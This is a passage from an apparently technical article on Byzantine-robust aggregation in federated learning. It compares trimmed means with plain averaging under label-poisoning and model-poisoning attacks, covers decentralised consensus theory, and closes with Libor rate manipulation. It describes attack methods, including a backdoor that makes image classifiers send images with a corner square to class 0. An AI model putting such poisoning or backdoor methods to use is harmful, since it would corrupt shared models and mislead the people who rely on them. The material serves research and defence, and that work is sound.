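The plain average might work better than trimming if trimming discards honest workers with rare data and attackers can do only limited harm. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, prove that it can when attackers falsify only the labels of their training data. Their example is a spam filter for a large organisation's email, where some users mark spam as legitimate. The poisoned workers follow the protocol exactly and report correct gradients for incorrectly labelled data.

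False labels have a limited effect on a gradient. In the digit example, if the worker with the 7s labels them all as 2s, its gradient for the pixel that is bright only in 7s changes from −0.9 to 0.1 for the weight to 7, and from 0.1 to −0.9 for the weight to 2. An honest worker could have sent either false value for some digit. Peng and colleagues assume that every poisoned gradient is within a distance A of the honest average, and that every honest gradient is within a distance ξ of it. For softmax regression, they prove that A is finite. They also show that A is at most of the same order as ξ when each honest worker holds a single class that no other honest worker has and the images have similar overall brightness.

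If a fraction α of the workers are poisoned, the plain average's error is α times the gap between the poisoned and honest averages, so it is at most αA. A robust rule's error is at most ρξ for some factor ρ, and Peng and colleagues prove that ρ cannot be below α/(1 − 2α) when α is less than a third. The trimmed mean with b = f achieves this minimum in a single coordinate, by the formula for a full push. The next table shows how large A can be before plain averaging loses its advantage over even the best possible robust rule.

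| Poisoned fraction α | Factor for plain average | Smallest factor for a robust rule | Plain average has the better bound if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.125 | A < 1.25ξ |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.33 | A < 1.67ξ |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.75 | A < 2.5ξ |

The squared gradient at the end of training has a floor proportional to α²A² for plain averaging and ρ²ξ² for a robust rule, with the same constant in both. Peng and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order α² times the smaller of A² and ξ² for any algorithm that does not know which workers are honest. Plain averaging is therefore within a constant factor of the best possible when A is at most on the order of ξ, whatever the value of α.

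The experiments used ten workers, one of them poisoned. The poisoned worker either changed each label b to 9 − b or replaced it with the label to which the current model assigned the lowest probability. The models were softmax regression and a small neural network on handwritten digits, and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

When all workers had similar data, plain averaging offered no advantage, and in softmax regression it was clearly less accurate than the robust rules. When each worker held a single class, every rule lost accuracy, but plain averaging lost the least on all three models. The trimmed mean failed outright on both neural networks. The measured values of A and ξ were close in this setting, as the theory requires.

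Peng and colleagues then varied the unevenness of the data and the share of labels that the poisoned worker changed, from none to all. On the most uneven data, plain averaging performed best at every share, including zero, where the robust rules were discarding only honest values. On slightly less uneven data, it performed best up to a share of 80%, but a robust rule did better when the worker changed every label.

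These were extreme divisions of the data. In the 2026 experiments with 20 workers, the trimmed mean still reached 88.1% accuracy when 70% of the data was sorted and six workers flipped labels.

The more serious limitation is the assumption that attackers change only labels. A server that uses the plain average has to be confident that nobody will send an arbitrary vector, since one such vector per round is enough to control the model. Someone who can change the labels on a phone may well be able to change the phone's reports too. Even an attacker who can alter only the training data might change more than the labels. In softmax regression, the gradient is proportional to pixel brightness, so bright enough fake images would make A as large as the attacker likes, unless the system limits pixel values. For neural networks, Peng and colleagues measured A in their experiments but did not prove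 a bound on it.

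## How much damage have attacks done in experiments?

When the workers have similar data, trimming protects against false labels. Yin and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with its 60,000 training images divided at random among the workers. The Byzantine workers changed every label y to 9 − y, so that a 0 became a 9, and otherwise followed the protocol. The server trimmed as many values from each end as there were Byzantine workers. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

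| Model | Workers | Byzantine | Plain average, no attack | Plain average | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 40 | 2 | 88.0 | 76.8 | 87.2 | 86.9 |
| Convolutional network | 10 | 1 | 94.3 | 77.3 | 87.4 | 90.7 |

When 2 of 40 workers mislabelled their data, accuracy fell by 11.2 percentage points with the plain average and by 1.1 points with the trimmed mean. For the convolutional network, it fell by 17.0 and 3.6 points, respectively.

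The plain average probably did so badly because the honest workers' gradients were so similar. In the first test, each worker had 1,500 images, which kept the differences small. Honest gradients also shrink as the model learns, while a worker with false labels keeps reporting a large gradient towards its own labelling. In many coordinates, its values are then far outside the honest range, and trimming handles such values well.

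These attackers were few and did not adapt to the rule. With 5% Byzantine workers and normally distributed honest values, no attack can shift a coordinate of the trimmed mean by more than about 0.11σ. Later experiments used more attackers, who adapted their values to the rule.

### Pushing every parameter the wrong way

Fang and colleagues tested the attack described earlier, which pushes each parameter opposite to the direction it would otherwise have moved. They used 100 workers, 20 of them Byzantine, and gave the server this number, so it set b = 20. The data were moderately uneven, with about half of the images of each class going to a single group of workers.

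The next table gives the share of test examples the trained model got wrong, averaged over 50 runs. An attacker with full knowledge sees what every honest worker reports, while one with partial knowledge sees only the data and the honest updates of its own 20 workers.

| Task | Trimmed mean: no attack | Partial | Full | Median: no attack | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
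| MNIST, neural network | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), neural network | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| CH-MNIST (tissue samples), neural network | 0.17 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Breast cancer diagnosis, neural network | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

In the first row, the attack more than quadrupled the error of logistic regression, even though the trimmed mean has a guarantee for that kind of model. This does not contradict the theorem. As Fang and colleagues point out, its rate leaves out constants that can determine whether a model is usable.

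Cruder attacks had almost no effect on the same task. Flipping labels raised the error from 0.12 to 0.13, and sending random values drawn from the honest distribution did not raise it. Fang and colleagues also tried an attack that moved the aggregate as far as possible, regardless of direction. Against the trimmed mean and the median, it did substantially less harm than the attack that pushed the aggregate opposite to the direction of learning.

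An attacker with partial knowledge has to guess each parameter's natural direction from the workers it controls. For the neural network on MNIST, it guessed right for 76% of the parameters on average. If every push had the same effect, the 24% that were wrong would cancel an equal number of right ones and leave about half of the full attack. The error rose by 0.08, about half of the 0.17 rise under the full attack, though error need not be exactly proportional to the push. With 50 workers instead of 100, the attacker guessed right for only 72% of the parameters, so a larger system made the attack slightly easier.

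The median did better than the trimmed mean on CH-MNIST and in logistic regression, but worse on the breast cancer data and with the neural network on MNIST. The two did about equally well on Fashion-MNIST under the full attack. The median's smaller shift on normal data therefore doesn't reliably predict how it will compare with the trimmed mean on uneven data.

Fang and colleagues also raised b above 20 in the logistic regression test, which lowered the error under attack and slightly raised the error without one. They attribute the drop to the server being more likely to trim the false values. But if the honest values were roughly normal, b = 20 already removed nearly all the false ones. The more likely reason is that a larger b partly restores the balance between the two ends, as explained earlier for symmetric data.

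One smaller test, on 6,000 images with logistic regression, compared the plain average with robust rules under the same attack. When the attacker had full knowledge, the error rose from 0.10 to 0.69 for the plain average, from 0.12 to 0.32 for the trimmed mean and from 0.13 to 0.21 for the median. The trimmed mean thus prevented more than half of the damage, although what remained was serious. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, concluded from early experiments that several robust rules "did little" against such attacks, which is too harsh a judgment of the trimmed mean.

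### False values that look ordinary

Baruch and colleagues studied attackers who report values within the range of honest workers' values. To measure how much a given bias matters, they first shifted the parameters reported by every worker by a fixed number of standard deviations, with no defence in place. The table shows the models' best accuracy in per cent.

| Shift in every coordinate | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
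|---|---|---|
| none | 96.1 | 59.6 |
| 0.5σ | 89.0 | 28.4 |
| 1σ | 82.4 | 20.9 |
| 1.5σ | 77.8 | 17.5 |

A shift of 0.5σ in every round cut accuracy by more than half on CIFAR-10 and by seven percentage points on MNIST, so even a bias such as 0.42σ, which sounds small, can matter. Baruch and colleagues attribute the larger drop on CIFAR-10 to the harder task, where honest workers' updates vary more and one standard deviation is therefore a larger step.

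In the attack, about 20% of the 51 workers reported values one standard deviation from the honest average for every parameter. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 28% with the plain average and by 45% with a rule labelled "Trimmed Mean". These must be relative losses, because the paper also reports a 66% drop for Krum, and accuracy without an attack was only 59.6%. On that reading, the undefended system did best, with about 43% accuracy, compared with about 33% for the trimming rule.

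The trimming rule was the variant that keeps the n − 2f values nearest to the median, and the choice matters here. For many workers and normally distributed honest values, one can calculate the shift that this attack causes in a single round:

- The plain average moves by 0.20σ.
- The symmetric trimmed mean moves by 0.31σ.
- The nearest-to-median rule moves by 0.51σ.

The third figure is so large because the false values first raise the median by 0.32σ. The rule then centres its selection on the raised median, so it keeps every false value and drops low honest values instead. The symmetric rule discards 37% of the false values. It still does worse than the plain average, but by about a third as much, so the 45% loss is probably larger than it would have been with symmetric trimming.

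### When averaging beats trimming

Baruch and colleagues ran a second test on MNIST, with 12 of the 51 workers (about 24%) reporting values 1.5σ from the honest average. The plain average again gave the best accuracy. The attack shifted it by 0.24 × 1.5σ = 0.36σ.

Suppose the false values are zσ above the honest average, and b = f. The server removes f values from the top, starting with the honest ones that lie above the false ones. Each of these saves one false value from removal. The number of false values that survive is therefore equal to the number of honest values above them (as long as there are no more than f of those). At the bottom, the server removes the f lowest honest values, as under a full push. Let z₁ again be the lower cut-off in standard deviations, and Φ the standard normal distribution function. The shift is then

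$$\frac{1-\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\Bigl[\varphi(z_1)-\varphi(z)+z\bigl(1-\Phi(z)\bigr)\Bigr]\sigma .$$

The first two terms come from the honest values the server keeps, and the last comes from the false values that remain after trimming. For α = 0.24, z₁ is −0.48.

| Distance of the false values | Shift of the plain average | Shift of the trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 0.12σ | 0.23σ |
| 1σ | 0.24σ | 0.40σ |
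| 1.5σ | 0.36σ | 0.48σ |
| 2σ | 0.48σ | 0.51σ |
| 2.5σ | 0.60σ | 0.52σ |
| 3σ | 0.72σ | 0.52σ |
| 10σ | 2.40σ | 0.52σ |

The plain average does worse than the trimmed mean once the false values are more than about 2.13σ away. With 10% or 20% Byzantine workers, this threshold is between 2.0σ and 2.1σ.

Attackers who report values 1.5σ above the honest mean already achieve 92% of the largest shift that trimming allows. About one honest worker in fifteen reports a value at least that high in any given coordinate, so checking coordinates one at a time would do little to distinguish attackers from honest workers.

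Plain averaging is still unsafe. Baruch and colleagues note that the attacker could use one worker to wreck the average, in case the server uses one, and the rest for the moderate attack. This would do little more damage than before to a server that trims.

The same paper used small changes to plant backdoors, which are hidden responses to a chosen pattern in the input. The attacker wanted the model to assign every image with a bright square in the corner to class 0. With 24% of the workers corrupt and the nearest-to-median rule, the MNIST model did this for 100% of the marked images, while its accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 96.1% to 95.3%. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked for 80.7% of the marked images, and ordinary accuracy fell from 59.6% to 55.6%. Under the plain average, the backdoor worked for only 36.9% of the marked images on MNIST and 7.3% on CIFAR-10, but a stronger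 version reached 100% on MNIST. Test accuracy, the measure in almost every other experiment here, would have been a poor way to detect these backdoors.

### Stronger attacks on the symmetric rule

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested the two earlier attacks and several new ones against the symmetric trimmed mean in *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021). In their tests, 20% of the workers were Byzantine, and b equalled the number of Byzantine workers. The table shows how many percentage points each attack reduced accuracy by when the attacker could see the honest updates. The "tailored" attack is one of the new ones and uses the server's aggregation rule. AlexNet and VGG11 are image-recognition networks, Purchase is a set of records in 100 classes, and FEMNIST contains letters and digits handwritten by 3,400 people, each treated as one worker.

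| Task | Accuracy, no attack | Loss, attack by Fang and colleagues | Loss, attack by Baruch and colleagues | Loss, tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 67.7 | 15.8 | 22.8 | 45.8 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 75.5 | 25.2 | 28.4 | 37.2 |
| Purchase | 92.0 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 23.4 |
| MNIST | 96.2 | 1.8 | 6.4 | 11.0 |
| FEMNIST | 86.7 | 7.2 | 19.1 | 24.3 |

So moderate false values also harm symmetric trimming, but how much depends heavily on the task. The attack by Fang and colleagues was much weaker than in their own experiments. On MNIST it raised the error by 1.8 points, compared with 17 points for their neural network. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr explain that the attack works on the artificially uneven data that Fang and colleagues generated, but poorly when the data are evenly spread or uneven in other ways.

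Values beyond the honest extreme already shift each coordinate as far as possible, so it is surprising that a stronger attack exists. However, the attacker can still choose the direction of the shift. The attack by Fang and colleagues pushes each parameter against the direction it would otherwise move. The push reverses whenever that direction changes, so over many rounds some of the pushes cancel. The best attack on CIFAR-10 instead lowers every coordinate of the gradient in every round. This constant bias can move the model much further, which probably explains much of the gap on CIFAR-10. It can't be the whole explanation, because the most effective attack on MNIST also opposed the honest average and still lowered accuracy by 11.0 points rather than 1.8.

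Hiding the honest updates from the attacker hardly helped. On CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, the tailored attack reduced accuracy by 45.0 points when the attacker knew only its own workers' data, compared with 45.8 points when it had full knowledge. An attacker that knew the honest updates but not the aggregation rule could still reduce accuracy by 41.6 points. On FEMNIST, such an attack reduced accuracy by 29.7 points, more than the tailored attack's 24.3.

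Sampling made a much larger difference. When the server used 10 of the 50 workers in each round instead of all of them, the tailored attack lowered AlexNet's accuracy by 14.0 points instead of 45.8. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute this to rounds in which the server selects very few Byzantine workers. That seems to be only part of the reason, since with 10 Byzantine workers among the 50, about 8% of samples contain none and 27% contain one, but the average is still two out of ten.

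### How many attackers are realistic?

The attacker controls between 5% and 24% of the workers in all of these experiments, and about 20% in the most damaging ones. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2022) that such shares make little sense for large systems. Their example is Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, which learns from its users' phones and has roughly a billion installations. An attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of them.

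They distinguish two kinds of attacker. One only feeds false data to the training software on its devices, and they put its realistic share at no more than 0.1% of all workers. The other breaks into the devices and sends updates that real data would likely never produce. This takes more effort, so they put its share at no more than 0.01%. This second attacker would have to buy devices at about $25 each, rent a network of hacked ones or build its own, then escape detection and keep up with changes to the software. They point out that someone with that much access could make money more directly through bank fraud or ransomware. An insider who could reach a tenth of all devices could probably also reach the server, where no aggregation rule would help.

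These limits come from surveys of the field and discussions with experts, not from counts of compromised devices. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, so they were well placed to know how such systems run, but they also had an interest in the outcome.

With Byzantine shares this small, attacks on the trimmed mean reduced accuracy by at most about one percentage point on FEMNIST, CIFAR-10 and Purchase. In a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% Byzantine workers, the model's accuracy kept improving. The effect should be small by a rough calculation too. If 0.01% of the workers are Byzantine and the server samples 50 per round, only one round in 200 includes any of them. A single Byzantine worker among 50 can shift a trimmed mean with b = 1 by about 0.05σ if the honest values are normal, which averages to 0.00025σ over all rounds.

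More surprisingly, the paper claims that even the plain average is "highly robust" at realistic shares of malicious workers. Its figures for this are inconsistent. When 0.01% of the workers send arbitrary updates on FEMNIST, accuracy falls by 10 points according to the introduction and by about 2 according to the results section. Either loss is small for a rule that one worker can break. But the paper scores each run by the best accuracy the model reached in any round. If a huge false update destroyed the model in round 300, the score could still come from round 299. An operator could recover that earlier model only by testing continually and keeping old copies.

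Fang and colleagues checked how much this way of scoring matters for the trimmed mean. For the neural network on MNIST, the error under the full attack was 0.23 at the end of training and 0.18 in the best round. Choosing the best round helps less there because the attack never causes a sudden collapse that the server could undo.

With 10% of workers Byzantine, a share that *Back to the Drawing Board* considers unrealistic, the trimmed mean lost more accuracy on FEMNIST than a simpler defence that only limits the length of each update. On CIFAR-10, the two lost about the same amount. The trimmed mean's theoretical guarantee covers both cases, so it did not predict which defence would do better.

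Whether the small shares of Byzantine workers are realistic depends mainly on whether attackers can create fake identities. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator keeps these out, and argue that a service with millions of fake accounts should fix that problem before it starts federated learning. Fang and colleagues assume that an attacker can add large numbers of fake devices. Where registration is open, as discussed earlier, the share of Byzantine workers depends more on the sign-up process than on the cost of hacking phones.

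The argument also changes for small groups of organisations. If ten hospitals train a model together, one dishonest hospital is 10% of the workers. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider it unlikely that such a participant would send false updates, because it is bound by contract, has professionally maintained software and would risk legal liability. In this setting they therefore tested only attacks in which a small share of the organisations' customers supply false data, and found no effect. Experiments of this kind cannot confirm that a bank or hospital would not manipulate its updates, because that is a judgement about incentives.

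According to *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), some researchers think the danger has been overstated because many attacks assume the attacker knows a great deal about the honest updates or the aggregation rule. For the trimmed mean, this second objection to the attack experiments is weaker than the first, since the number of attackers mattered far more than their knowledge. Full knowledge mattered a lot in the logistic regression test by Fang and colleagues, but it made almost no difference on CH-MNIST or to the tailored attack on CIFAR-10.

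### Tests since 2025

Newer experiments have mostly kept the large attacker shares but returned to simpler attacks. In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025) compared the trimmed mean with several other rules on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used ten workers and included cases where at least half were malicious, which no trimmed mean can withstand. The attackers acted independently, flipping labels, reversing the signs of their updates or adding random noise with mean 0.25 and standard deviation 1. Because its mean is positive, the noise crudely pushes updates upward. A rule that scores each worker's model on trusted data held by the server did better than the trimmed mean.

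The other recent tests described earlier, on choosing b, uneven data and aircraft engines, are similar in scale, with at most 20 workers. Their attackers also relied on random noise, reversed signs or flipped labels, and none tried to find the direction in which a trimmed mean is weakest. A trimmed mean that does well in these tests could therefore still suffer losses like the 11 to 46 points that better-designed attacks caused in 2021. Where it did badly, the only reason may be that b was too small or the data too uneven.

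*XFED* (2026) presents an attack against Byzantine-robust classifiers in which the malicious workers do not collude. Collusion is not needed to bias a trimmed mean, because attackers who independently push the same way have the same effect as a coordinated group if their values are high enough.

All the models in these experiments, including AlexNet and VGG11 from the early 2010s, are small by the standards of 2026. The losses measured on them do not carry over directly to a language model with billions of parameters, because the harm depends on how large the bias is relative to the honest average gradient. A bias of 0.4σ hardly matters in a coordinate where that average is 5σ, but it reverses the step where the average is 0.2σ in the opposite direction.

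## What happens when workers must agree without a server?

In systems without a server, each worker, called a node in this setting, keeps its own copy of the model and exchanges values directly with other nodes. Each node aggregates the values it receives, so honest nodes can end up with different results. They need a way to bring their values closer together even if up to f Byzantine nodes interfere.

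The usual method is repeated trimming. In each round, every honest node sends its current value to its neighbours, the nodes it is connected to. It then replaces that value with the trimmed mean of its own value and the ones it receives, using b = f.

There are three properties one might want from this process:

- Agreement: the honest nodes' values become as close to each other as required.
- Validity: the value they agree on lies within the range of the honest starting values.
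- Accuracy: that value equals the average of the honest starting values.

Dolev and colleagues' 1986 definition of approximate agreement requires agreement and validity, but not accuracy. That is enough for synchronising clocks or combining sensor readings, where any value within the range of the honest values is acceptable. Training a model on everyone's data also requires accuracy, which trimming cannot guarantee.

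### Four nodes, one of them Byzantine

Suppose nodes A, B and C are honest and start at 1, 2 and 6. Node D is Byzantine and reports 100 to all of them. Each honest node has the list 1, 2, 6, 100, discards 1 and 100, and averages 2 and 6. After one round all three are at 4, so they agree on a value within the honest range. But the honest average is 3. The result is too high because the nodes discard D's 100 instead of the 6, just as a server would. If D had reported −100, the others would have agreed on 1.5. By reporting a number between 1 and 6, D can produce any result from 1.5 to 4.

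No other rule can guarantee accuracy either, because the same reports can fit different honest averages, as in the earlier example of zeros and ones.

Without a server, D can also tell each node something different. Here is one round in which it does:

| Node | Starting value | D's report to it | Values it keeps | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −100 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 |
| B | 2 | 100 | 2 and 6 | 4 |
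| C | 6 | 100 | 2 and 6 | 4 |

The honest nodes now disagree, but the gap between their highest and lowest values has shrunk from 5 to 2.5. If D does the same again, A moves to 2.75 while B and C stay at 4, and the gap halves again. After nine rounds it is below 0.01, and all three are close to 4. Sending different values to different nodes delays agreement here, but does not let D push the final value any further. Every honest value is between 1.5 and 4 after the first round, whatever D sends, and later rounds cannot move it outside that range.

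Dolev and colleagues note that the nodes could prevent the delay by first running a full Byzantine Generals protocol for each starting value. All honest nodes would then hold the same list, including the same number from D, and would get identical results from one trim. Dolev's group preferred repeated trimming because it is simpler and also works when messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive, where no algorithm that always finishes can guarantee exact agreement. Neither method improves accuracy, since trimming a shared list of 1, 2, 6 and 100 still gives 4.

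### How many nodes it takes, and how long

When a server aggregates the updates, trimming keeps the result within the range of honest values as long as fewer than half of the workers are Byzantine. Without a server, Byzantine workers can send different values to different nodes, so this holds only if fewer than a third of the workers are Byzantine (n > 3f, for n workers of which f are Byzantine).

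With three nodes, one dishonest node can keep the other two from agreeing. Suppose the honest nodes start at 0 and 1, and the dishonest node sends −1 to the first and 2 to the second. Each honest node drops the highest and lowest values it has, so the first keeps 0 from −1, 0, 1 and the second keeps 1 from 0, 1, 2. If the dishonest node sends the same values every round, the honest nodes stay at 0 and 1.

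*Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs* (Vaidya, Tseng and Liang, 2012) proves that no other rule would help if it uses only the current values and keeps every new value within the range of the current honest values. The node at 0 cannot tell which of the other two is lying. If the report of 1 is false, the honest values are −1 and 0, so its new value must not be above 0. If the report of −1 is false, the honest values are 0 and 1, so its new value must not be below 0. It therefore has to stay at 0, and by the same argument the other honest node has to stay at 1.

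Just above the limit, the ordinary trimmed mean can converge slowly. For example, a network of 31 nodes might have 10 Byzantine nodes, 10 honest nodes at 0 and 11 honest nodes at 1. The Byzantine nodes report very low values to the honest nodes at 0 and very high values to those at 1. Each node at 0 keeps the 11 lowest honest values, ten zeros and a one, and moves to 1/11. Each node at 1 keeps eleven ones and stays at 1. If the Byzantine nodes repeat the attack every round, the gap shrinks to only 10/11 of its previous size each time and takes 49 rounds to fall below 1% of its initial size.

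This is why the method by Dolev and colleagues averages only the lowest surviving value and every f-th one after it. In the same example, the nodes at 0 average one 0 and one 1 and move to 0.5, so the gap halves every round and seven rounds are enough. When f = 1, the selection includes every surviving value, so the method is the ordinary trimmed mean. Dolev and colleagues also prove that no rule whose result always stays in the honest range can guarantee a larger reduction in a single round.

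If messages have no time limit, a node cannot tell a slow node from a dead one, so it waits for only n − f values. The lists of two honest nodes can then differ in up to 2f places, because some reports may be false and the two may have heard from different honest nodes. For this case, Dolev and colleagues give an algorithm that requires n > 5f.

### Nodes that hear only from their neighbours

In a large network, most nodes are connected to only a few others, and trimming can then prevent agreement even when no node sends false values. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two groups of four nodes. Each node is connected to everyone in its own group and to two nodes in the other. If one group starts at 0 and the other at 1, and f = 2, every node discards the two values from the other group as extreme, so no node ever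 changes its value.

This network is well connected by the usual measure, since splitting it requires removing at least five nodes. That is enough to withstand two Byzantine nodes if the nodes relay messages over several independent routes. But a node that trims needs enough *direct* connections to nodes outside its group.

LeBlanc and colleagues call a network r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of nodes, at least one group has a member with r or more neighbours outside its own group. With r = f + 1, that member can't discard all the outside values when they are all above or all below its own, so at least one of them moves its value towards theirs.

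The member with the outside connections might itself be Byzantine and refuse to change its value. An (r, s)-robust network addresses this by having more nodes with outside connections. For any two non-overlapping groups, either every node in at least one group has at least r neighbours outside that group, or at least s nodes across the two groups have at least r neighbours outside their own group.

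The rule in their paper differs slightly from the one above. A node never discards its own value, which is certain to be genuine. It removes up to f of the neighbours' values above its own and up to f below. The next table gives the exact conditions under which this rule achieves agreement and validity with up to f Byzantine nodes anywhere in the network.

| Reports from a Byzantine node | Condition on the network | Condition if all nodes are connected |
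|---|---|---|
| The same to every neighbour | It is (f + 1, f + 1)-robust | n > 2f |
| Possibly different to each neighbour | The honest nodes alone form an (f + 1)-robust network | n > 3f |

The first row applies to radio broadcasts, for example, where all neighbours receive the same message. For the second row, a (2f + 1)-robust network is sufficient, and a designer can check this without knowing which nodes are Byzantine. Vaidya and colleagues had already found an equivalent condition for the second row, and they also show that each node must receive values from at least 2f + 1 others.

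Checking these conditions means examining every pair of groups, and LeBlanc and colleagues knew of no efficient way to do it. Building a suitable network is easier. A small (r, s)-robust network stays (r, s)-robust as it grows if each new node listens to at least r + s − 1 existing ones.

In a simulation with 14 nodes, the best-connected node tried to drag the others out of their starting range, which succeeded against plain averaging but failed against trimming. LeBlanc and colleagues add that this node could still bring the others to any value from 0 to 1 by holding its own value there. This can't be true of every network, because in the four-node example their rule leaves every honest value at or below 4.67 after one round, whatever D sends, so the honest nodes could never agree on 6.

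### From agreeing on a number to training a model

In training, each node i has a loss F_i instead of a fixed value, and the honest nodes would like to minimise the average of their losses. Su and Vaidya (2016), in *Fault-Tolerant Multi-Agent Optimization*, show that no algorithm can guarantee this when there are Byzantine nodes. Their algorithm instead brings the honest nodes to a common minimum of some weighted average,

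$$\sum_{i\in H}\alpha_i F_i(w),\qquad \alpha_i\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{i\in H}\alpha_i=1,$$

where H is the set of honest nodes. Nobody sets the weights α_i. They depend partly on what the Byzantine nodes report. If h is the number of honest nodes, the guarantee is that

$$\text{at least } h-f \text{ of the weights are at least } \frac{1}{2(h-f)}.$$

With ten nodes, two of them Byzantine, at least six of the eight honest nodes have a weight of 1/12 or more, compared with 1/8 each if the weights were equal. The other two honest nodes may have no influence, and Su and Vaidya prove that no algorithm can guarantee more than h − f non-zero weights.

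The result applies to fully connected networks with n > 3f and to single-parameter models whose losses are convex and smooth, with bounded gradients. A later version, Su and Vaidya's *Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Optimization*, sets out the algorithm. In each round, a node sends its neighbours its current parameter and its gradient. It trims the parameters it receives and averages the rest with its own. It also trims the gradients, but takes the midpoint of the largest and smallest that remain instead of averaging them. Finally, it steps from the averaged parameter in the direction opposite to that midpoint, using a step size that shrinks over time.

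Suppose the honest nodes A, B and C in the four-node example have the losses (w − 1)²/2, (w − 2)²/2 and (w − 6)²/2, with w limited to some interval so that the gradients are bounded. If D always reports a very low gradient, each honest node discards it along with the highest gradient, which comes from A. The midpoint of the other two is w − 4 once the nodes agree on w, so they settle at 4. The weights are 0 for A and ½ each for B and C, so A's data have no effect on the model. The guarantee also allows weights of 0, ¼ and ¾, which would give an even worse result, with the minimum at 5.

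The weights matter only to the extent that the honest losses disagree. Su and Vaidya give an example in which one honest loss has its minimum at 0, another is at its minimum everywhere from 0 to 1, and a third is at its minimum everywhere from −1 to 0. Any two of these losses together have their minimum at 0, so giving the remaining one no weight does no harm.

The later paper extends the theorem to networks that are not fully connected, where the guarantee can be much weaker. The number of honest nodes sure to have some weight is then the smallest value, over all honest nodes, of

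$$d_i+1-f_i-f,$$

where d_i is the number of neighbours node i hears from and f_i is how many of those are Byzantine. Take a network of 100 nodes with f = 2, in which one honest node hears from only five others, two of them Byzantine. The formula gives 5 + 1 − 2 − 2 = 2, so the theorem ensures a non-zero weight for only two of the 98 honest nodes. The true number may be higher, and Su and Vaidya leave the trade-off between connections and weights as an open problem. It is also open whether the lower limit of 1/(2(h − f)) in a fully connected network can be raised. It cannot exceed twice that value, since h − f weights have to fit into a total of 1.

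### Recent results on training over networks

Later work also requires accuracy. *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (2025) describes "averaging agreement", in which the honest nodes' results must also be close to the average of their inputs. It cites an earlier proof that solving this problem is equivalent to training a model together without a server. The paper studies the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the reported vectors. In its worst-case analysis, nodes that repeatedly apply this rule may not reach agreement, whereas trimming guarantees agreement in each coordinate on a suitable network.

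*Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2026) compares trimming with a plain weighted average when Byzantine nodes falsify only their labels. Ten nodes each held images of a single handwritten digit, and one of them changed every label y to 9 − y. The weighted average stayed accurate on both network layouts tested. On one layout, the trimmed mean and four other robust rules lost a lot of accuracy and did worse than the weighted average.

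This is partly because each node trims only the values available to it. If one node in ten is poisoned, the poisoned fraction is 10% across the network but 25% for a node that has the poisoned node among its three neighbours and also counts its own value. That increase quadruples the factor α/(1 − 2α) in the trimmed mean's error.

Trimming also gives honest nodes unequal influence, even when nobody lies. Suppose three nodes stand in a line and start at 0, 7 and 0. If each repeatedly averages its own value with its neighbors', they agree on 3 instead of the true average, 7/3, because the middle node's value enters three averages and the others' enter only two. Plain weighted averaging can correct this with weights chosen so that each node's value receives a total weight of 1 across the next round's averages. Trimming has no such correction, because the values a node discards, and therefore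 the weights, change from round to round.

The third problem arises when honest nodes are connected only through a poisoned one. If the poisoned node follows the protocol, it still passes on what it learns from both sides. The weighted average uses this information, but trimming may discard it.

As with a server, these advantages can disappear if attackers change more than labels. LeBlanc and colleagues note that under plain averaging, a single node can bring all the others to any value by holding its own value fixed there.

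## Has a trimmed mean been manipulated in practice?

The best-documented case comes from finance. The London Interbank Offered Rate, or Libor, was a trimmed mean of the interest rates that large banks submitted every working day, with roughly the highest and lowest quarters left out. The banks had money at stake in the result, and investigators later obtained many of their employees' emails and phone calls, which show how people behave when they can profit from moving a trimmed mean.

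### Why banks wanted to move the rate

Each bank on the Libor panel had to submit an estimate of the rate at which it could borrow from other banks just before 11 a.m. Hou and Skeie (2014) point out in *LIBOR* that a bank claiming it could borrow $100 million at 3.5% did not have to show that anyone had lent it money at that rate. The US-dollar panel had 16 banks until 2011. The calculation dropped the four highest and four lowest submissions and averaged the other eight, so n = 16 and b = 4. Euribor, the equivalent for the euro, had a panel of about 40 banks and dropped 15% at each end.

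Banks had two reasons to submit false rates. One was to profit from their trading positions. In an interest-rate swap, one side pays a fixed rate and the other pays a floating rate, usually Libor or Euribor. A bank receiving the floating rate gains if that rate is high on the day that determines the payment, and a bank paying it gains if it is low. The same bank could therefore want a high rate one day and a low rate the next.

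The other reason was reputation. Every bank's submission was public, and a high one suggested that lenders considered the bank risky. During the financial crisis, this gave banks a reason to submit low rates regardless of the effect on Libor.

### What investigators found at Barclays

In June 2012, Barclays settled with British and American authorities. The *Final Notice* (2012) from the FSA, then Britain's financial regulator, records at least 257 requests from traders to the bank's submitters for high or low rates between 2005 and 2009. The FSA compared 111 of the dollar Libor requests with what Barclays then submitted. About 70% of the submissions matched the request, 14% did not, and the rest were unclear.

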